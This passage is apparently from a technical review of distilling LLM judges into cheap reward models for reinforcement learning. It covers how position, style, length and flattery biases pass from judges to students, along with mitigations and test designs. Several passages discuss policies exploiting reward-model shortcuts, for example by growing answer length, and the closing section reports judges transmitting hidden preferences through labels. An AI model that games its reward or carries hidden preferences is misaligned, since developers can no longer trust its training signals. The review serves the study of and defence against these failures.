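In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write its grading rules as Python programs. Each program scores one answer to a request, using features such as how far the topic drifts between sentences or whether the text breaks off. The team generated 80 programs from ten rubrics and used 500 labelled pairs to select the best ones. Given two answers, a program votes for the one it scores higher, or abstains if the gap is small. A statistical model then weights the votes by each program's estimated accuracy.

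Across five preference datasets, the programs were 78.1% accurate, about the same as OLMo-2-13B, and judged 47 times as many pairs per second. GPT-5 with reasoning was 85.7% accurate. However, OLMo-2-13B is a weak baseline. When two answers were equally good, it changed 94% of its verdicts after their order was reversed. The programs changed none because they score each answer separately, but they were still susceptible to other biases.

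Using 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Huang and colleagues also trained a scalar student with 3 billion parameters on the programs' labels and compared it with a student trained on GPT-4's labels.

| Dataset and labeller | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
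| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much. None of these students did well on RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%, although Huang and colleagues emphasise the higher scores there. On the datasets they were trained for, the students scored five to seven points lower with the programs' labels. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy with the programs or with these students, so it is unknown how quickly a policy would learn to exploit such simple rules.

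The main advantage is that relabelling is cheap. Labelling with GPT-4 cost about 1.8 cents per pair, so the savings covered the cost of writing the programs after about 400 pairs, and labelling the policy's new answers adds no API cost. But the programs would need checking against a better judge as the policy changes, since they miss any trick that their rules don't cover.

### Distilling judges made of several models

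The shopping platform Taobao uses a language model to predict what customers might want and to write short explanations of its recommendations. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a multi-step judge for these texts. Separate evaluators assess each quality, such as relevance or clarity, and a final reviewer combines their findings into a grade of superior, average or bad. With a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model in these roles, the judge agreed with people about which explanations were superior 70.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a judge that graded in one step.

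The full judge was too slow for reinforcement learning, and its three grades (superior, average and bad) give the policy little detail to learn from. The team therefore modified the judge model to output a single score instead of text, and trained the modified model on the grades. The loss compares each text with all the lower-graded texts in the batch. If there is only one lower-graded text, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

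The student model is as large as the judge, so it saves compute by processing the text once and generating nothing. The judge needs eight calls to assess an explanation, one for each of seven qualities and one for the final reviewer. With the text lengths of the worked example, the student's single scoring pass needs about a thirteenth as many operations as those eight calls.

The policy did better when the student's loss used comparisons between grades than when it used each text separately. People rated 40.7% of the policy's explanations as high quality, compared with 37.6%, and the hit rate for predicted product tags was 32.6%, compared with 31.2%. The report describes repeating the cycle, with the judge grading the improved policy's texts and the student learning from the new grades, but it includes no run with the full judge as the reward.

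Distillation can also replace several specialised judges with one that still writes out its reasoning. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter judges, for mathematics, code and safety, and distilled them into one student of the same size. The student writes its own assessment of a pair of responses, and the judge for that subject scores each token by how likely the judge would have been to write it. This gives the student feedback on its reasoning as well as its verdict.

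| Starting model | Three specialised judges | One judge trained on all subjects by reinforcement learning | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4% | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.1% | 72.7% | 76.1% |

These are average accuracies over 16 sets of test pairs, with each specialised judge tested on its own subject. The student keeps most of the specialists' accuracy or slightly exceeds it, and the developer hosts one model instead of three, but each call is no cheaper. Giving the teachers written criteria during distillation raised the DeepSeek-based student's accuracy by 1.7 points but lengthened its assessments from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens. At the prices in the worked example, a pairwise call of that length costs about a tenth of a cent, three times as much as one with 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

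Training such a student also takes far more compute than training a scalar one. Su and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps, with 1,024 assessments per step, on 16 H800 GPUs. At about 4,000 tokens per assessment, generating the assessments, having the teachers rate them and training the student on them would take roughly as many operations as nine or ten million of the example's pairwise calls. That is almost half of the 21 million calls needed to judge a million rollouts directly, and it doesn't include training the three teachers.

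## Whether the cheap reward model keeps the debiasing

Replacing a panel of judges with a student model that outputs a single score saves most of the judging compute, but this only helps if the student's scores are as free of bias as the panel's labels. Distillation mostly removes position bias, but style preferences in the labels pass to the student. The student can also learn preferences that none of the judges had.

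### Position bias

A scalar student reads one answer at a time, so it can't favour an answer because of its position. Position bias in the teacher can still distort the labels the student learns from, and the harm depends on how the program ordered the answers when collecting the labels.

If the program chose the order of the answers at random, position bias helps each answer equally often. The student then learns smaller score gaps, but GRPO largely undoes this when it divides by the standard deviation. In the log-odds model, a verdict depends on the sum of quality and style, so the position offset weakens the effects of both by the same factor, and a bullet point still makes up for the same loss of quality as before.

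The bias does much more harm when an answer's position depends on its source. Suppose the program always shows model X's answers first and model Y's second, and the judge has an offset of 1.5 towards the first answer. When the answers are equally good, X wins 82% of the time. The student isn't given the order, but it can detect X's style, and it minimises its loss by giving that style a bonus of 1.5, three times the real quality difference in the earlier example. If X comes first in only 60% of pairs, the bonus is still about 0.26.

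Such patterns occur in real data. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* points out that CALM, a collection of tests for judge biases, always shows the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would look perfect. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order for their largest labelling model, it chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it chose the first. If they had used only one order, about 17% of the labels would have gone to the first answer regardless of its content. Randomising the order takes no extra compute and prevents the link between an answer's position and its source.

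A student that reads two answers together can have its own position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested eight typed decision models, which read a pair of answers and return a probability for each without generating text. Swapping the order of the answers changed up to 24% of their verdicts, after subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent again. The same measure was at most 6% for five language-model judges from 2026.

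Two of the eight models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which the study also tested as an ordinary judge. When the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the ordinary judge changed 6% of its verdicts, while the fine-tuned models changed 26% and 27%. Turning a judge into a cheaper model can therefore add a bias that the judge hardly has. The cause could be the fine-tuning, the different request format or the missing explanation. Averaging the probabilities from both answer orders removes the position bias. This requires a second call, which is affordable because the typical 2026 judge costs 37 times as much per verdict.

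### Style and shared taste

A judge's preference for a style affects the label in the same way whichever answer it sees first. Suppose two answers are equally good, and bullet points raise one answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. A student that fits this label exactly adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the reward for bullet points. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that random labelling errors by human annotators do limited damage, but errors that consistently favour the same trait become part of the reward. Using a panel of judges removes only the preferences that its members don't share.

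The student can also learn a bias from perfectly fair labels. Suppose the teacher scores quality alone, but in the training answers quality has a correlation of 0.5 with length, because thorough answers tend to be longer. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The student can measure length exactly, but its estimate of quality contains an error with a variance of 1. The linear formula that best predicts the teacher's score is then

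student's score = 0.43 × estimated quality + 0.29 × length

Length gets a positive weight because it contains information about quality that the student's own estimate lacks. This makes the student more accurate on the training data. But a policy can add length without adding quality, and the student will reward it for doing so.

The table shows variations of the example. The last column shows how much quality would have to improve to raise the score as much as two standard deviations of extra length.

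| Teacher | Variance of the student's error | Correlation of length and quality | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Quality equal to the extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| Ignores length | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Ignores length | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 0.2 × length | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| Adds 0.2 × length | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

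The teacher's bonus for length passes to the student in full, and the shortcut adds to it. In the fourth row, debiasing the teacher completely would lower the value of extra length only from 2.3 to 1.3. To remove the rest, the developer needs a student that measures quality more accurately, or training pairs in which length and quality are unrelated.

### Shortcuts in real training data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such correlations in 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection of preference data that many open reward models use. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

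They then tested four reward models trained on this collection and three language models used as judges. For each of five features, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. It first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both versions contained the same traces of rewriting. Three people compared the answers in each pair.

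Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their data.

However, the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% can occur without the student learning an exaggerated bonus. A student that reproduces the 65.5% exactly gives lists a bonus of 0.64. When two answers don't differ in anything else, even a small bonus decides every comparison. The same happens in GRPO when the rollouts in a group are almost equally good. So a modest imbalance in the labels can become a strong incentive in training even if the student fits the labels perfectly.

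Some of these preferences are not errors. For list formatting, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, but for jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than half. The three language-model judges chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A panel of these judges would pass that preference on to its student regardless of the order in which the panel saw the answers.

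To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the preferred answer is ranked above the rejected answer, rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The models had favoured flattery and structure no more often than people did, so the extra pairs made them too averse to both. A developer should measure a student's bias before adding pairs to correct it.

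### What happened to an ordinary teacher's student

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of distillation. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off. Four other models answered 10,000 requests. For each request, the teacher scored two of the answers from 1 to 10 in a single call. In plain distillation, the student learned only which answer scored higher, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

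One test was RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in the easy part and the wrong one in the hard part. EvalBiasBench is much smaller and contains pairs designed to expose particular biases. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each scorer judged correctly.

| Scorer | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | EvalBiasBench, all | EvalBiasBench, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.8 | 48.2 | 70.0 | 44.1 |
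| Its student, plain distillation | 91.9 | 13.6 | 30.0 | 5.9 |
| Its student, full method | 86.4 | 32.2 | 57.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 83.6 | 52.1 | 75.0 | 47.1 |
| Its student, plain distillation | 89.8 | 19.8 | 47.5 | 11.8 |
| Its student, full method | 87.2 | 34.6 | 63.8 | 29.4 |
| Student model as judge, untrained | 69.6 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 20.6 |

Plain distillation made the students better than their teachers on the easy part and far worse on the hard part, as would be expected if the students relied on style. GPT-4o's student chose the wrong but better-styled answer in 86% of the hard pairs. The gap between the easy and hard parts was 36 points for GPT-4o and 78 for its student.

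The full method changes the training in three ways. First, the student trains on edited pairs of answers as well as the original pairs. To make an edited pair, the teacher writes its own answer to the request, explains what is wrong with the rejected answer, and corrects the rejected answer with as few edits as possible. If an answer says that `L[0]` returns the last element of a Python list, the corrected version says `L[-1]` and keeps every other word. The rejected and corrected answers then have almost the same length and style, so the student can't use length or style to tell them apart.

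The second change is to train the student on the size of the difference in quality, with the loss

loss = ((r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l))²

where r is the student's score, s is the teacher's, and w and l mark the better and worse answers. When the teacher scores a corrected answer, it sees its own critique and the score it gave the original. Without this context, it often gave the two versions nearly equal scores. Finally, the student keeps its ability to generate text and also learns to predict the teacher's answers, which should preserve its general knowledge of language.

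| Training, adding one change at a time | Hard part, GPT-4o as teacher | Hard part, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 13.6 | 19.8 |
| With score differences | 19.0 | 25.3 |
| With edited pairs | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| With text prediction | 32.2 | 34.6 |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the edited pairs gave most of the gain, as expected from the length example. With Qwen3-14B, the three changes contributed about equally. Text prediction lowered the hard score of GPT-4o's student but raised its average over all parts. Halving the weight on text prediction gave a hard score of 37.7%, but Zhou and colleagues chose the weight with the best average. A developer who mainly wants to avoid style bias would choose a different weight.

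Soft labels also helped, but less. One comparison method replaced the hard labels with probabilities based on the teacher's scores, and its students reached 22.2% and 24.6% on the hard part.

The student's small size doesn't explain the collapse. The same 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on the hard part when it acted as a judge without any training. It scored 43.2% when Zhou and colleagues trained it with the plain loss on the original pairs and labels from the dataset they had taken the requests from. The problem therefore lay in the new pairs, their labels or both, and the experiment can't separate the two. With the original pairs, the full method scored 42.0% and 40.5% on the hard part, slightly below the plain loss, so its advantage there seems to depend on starting with poor pairs.

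More labels of the same kind helped little. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 requests raised the hard scores of the plainly distilled students from 10.3% to 13.6% and from 15.2% to 19.8%. A larger student might do better, since it could judge quality more accurately, but Zhou and colleagues tested only one size.

These results provide little evidence about whether a student trained by a debiased teacher stays debiased. The teachers' prompt told them not to let the order influence their scores and not to explain their verdicts, but Zhou and colleagues describe no order swapping and no panel. Both teachers were also close to chance on the hard part, so many of their labels probably already contained a style bias. The comparison of teacher and student does suggest how much bias distillation can add, and a student of better judges would also be at risk of this added bias.

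### Longer answers after policy training

Zhou and colleagues also used the students of GPT-4o as reward models to train Llama-3-8B. They tried three reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, on two sets of prompts. The full method produced better policies than plain distillation in all six comparisons. The average length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.9% before reinforcement learning to 19.0% with the full method and 16.6% with plain distillation.

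But with either student, the answers grew to 2.2 times their original length on average over the six runs. The better student was three times as accurate on the benchmark's length pairs, but this didn't lead to shorter answers, perhaps because both students were still far below chance on those pairs. The benchmark is also weak evidence because its percentages imply only 17 length pairs, so a single pair moves the result by almost six points. Some of the growth may be an improvement, since the original answers were short.

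GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers and had also taught the students, so the win rates can't reveal any preferences the students inherited from it. In a separate test on customer-service conversations, five experts rated the policies' answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.5 for the full method, 3.4 for plain distillation and 3.1 for the original model.

### Biases in current reward models

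Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five scalar reward models, four of them recent and near the state of the art. Three of these belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models and an earlier reward model labelled and filtered part of the family's training data without human annotators. These models were therefore trained partly on the judgments of language models, on a much larger scale than in the RM-Distiller experiments.

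For the length test, Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems, each with a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length, and a long version of the correct one. The short solutions averaged about 170 to 180 words and the long ones 477. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after the correction below |
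|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of equal length, but it is strongly biased toward long ones. The four newer models are biased toward short solutions, probably because their developers selected training data to prevent a bias toward length. A policy trained with one of them could learn to leave out useful steps.

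The models also penalised doubt, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred responses that agreed with it in 24–63% of cases, even though Fein and colleagues included only questions that each model judged correctly without the suggestion.

Position can matter within a single answer too. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied with where the correct option was listed. The standard deviation across the four places was between 7.6 and 27.7 points on mathematics questions and, for the Skywork models, at most 2 points on general knowledge. When the question listed the options in a sentence, the newer models favoured the first option and the older one favoured the last. All the rollouts in a group answer the same question, so a rollout that picks the favoured option gets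 a higher reward than it should. Swapping answers during labelling can't prevent this, because the list is part of the question. Shuffling the options in the training prompts at least stops the policy from learning to prefer one place.

Fein and colleagues found a correction that needs no retraining and almost no compute. They average the reward model's internal state over long solutions and over short ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. For every new answer, they remove the part of the internal state h that lies along it:

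corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The usual final layer then computes the score. The relevant measure for GRPO is the correlation between reward and length within a prompt. On new AlpacaEval prompts with 64 answers each, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method also reduced the penalty for doubt and, in some models, the effect of an option's position. It didn't work for agreement with the user. Removing that direction made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, or had other side effects.

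### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether debiased labels produce a less biased student. Such a test would train the same student model on labels from a judge that saw the answers in one order or in both, or on labels from one judge or a panel, and then compare the resulting students and the policies trained with them. *JudgePanel* (2026) comes close by training one compact judge to carry out a panel's deliberation, which avoids running several models. A scalar student, however, learns only from the panel's final labels.

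The labels for such an experiment would be cheap, because one set of verdicts can serve every condition. If three judges compare 20,000 pairs in both orders, a program can build four sets of labels from the same 120,000 verdicts:

| Labels | Verdicts used per pair | Expected difference from the first set |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one random order | 1 | – |
| One judge, both orders | 2 | Less noise, same style bias |
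| Three judges, one random order each | 3 | Less of each judge's own taste |
| Three judges, both orders | 6 | Both of these, same shared taste |

A fifth set, in which one source's answers always come first, would test whether a fixed order turns position bias into a preference for that source's style. Judging each pair in a second order doesn't act on style bias directly, but it could reduce that bias if noisy labels make a student rely more on easily learned features, such as length.

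*BiasReducer* (2026) offers a good template for evaluating the policies. It compares pairs of GRPO runs that share a starting policy, prompts and training schedule, and differ only in the reward model's final layer. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 rates the policies' answers to 100 new prompts, using one grading prompt for quality and another for unnecessary length, unsupported confidence and flattery.

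The new experiment should repeat each condition, because chance differences between runs were large in several of the studies above. It should also include a policy trained directly on the full panel's verdicts, to show how much is lost in distillation. The experiment would use three students for each of the four main label sets, a run of 100,000 rollouts per student, and one directly judged run. At peak speed in the worked example, this would take about 86 GPU-hours. A university laboratory could afford even several times that.

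### Checking a student

Until such results exist, developers have to test their own students. The most direct test uses matched pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in one feature. Developers can make these pairs by taking rollouts from the policy, having a model add or remove the feature, and rewriting both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

The feature should appear on the better answer in some pairs and on the worse one in others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* shows why with invented citations, which the typed decision models were biased against. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. If only the worse answers had been given citations, the bias would have looked like higher accuracy.

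The developer should also measure changes in the score, since a reward can change even when the verdict doesn't. For four of the biases in that study, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts. In the group with rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, adding 0.10 to the third rollout's reward raises its advantage from 0 to about +0.41.

Running the teacher on the same pairs shows where a bias comes from. If the teacher has it too, the labels need fixing by changing the prompt or the judges. If only the student has it, improving the training pairs or applying the linear correction is more promising.

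A second test measures the student's agreement with the full judge on the policy's current rollouts as well as on the labelled set. The program should compare rollouts from the same group, because GRPO uses the differences between them. With 500 pairs and an agreement of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a fall to 70% would be clear. Judging the 500 pairs with a panel of three in both orders takes 3,000 calls, or about 90 cents in the worked example. The developer can also split the pairs by whether the student scored the longer answer higher. If agreement is much lower when it did, the student is probably favouring answers for their length.

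Neither test will reveal a bias shared by the student and all the judges unless the developer thinks to look for it. The student's high agreement with the teacher did not prevent exploitation in the Meta and Yale study, so people should also read some of the answers. Human checks on matched pairs are affordable. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per submission, so three opinions on each of 100 pairs cost about $300 per feature.

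A judge can pass on some preferences through labels that show a reader no sign of them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write number sequences, then had a judge that was instructed to love a particular animal choose between them. Training on the judge's choices made the model more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and training on the reversed choices had the opposite effect. The program picked the sequences whose probability the instruction changed most, which probably made the signal stronger than in ordinary labels.

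In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect with GRPO, where the policy received only the judge's scores for syllables or numbers the policy had invented. Of 48 combinations of model, animals and method, 17 showed a clear transfer. The effect was small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the policy. Their policies had less than 2 billion parameters, and their judges scored text by its probability instead of writing verdicts, so the risk in ordinary judging is uncertain. Choosing at least some judges from outside the policy's family is an easy precaution.
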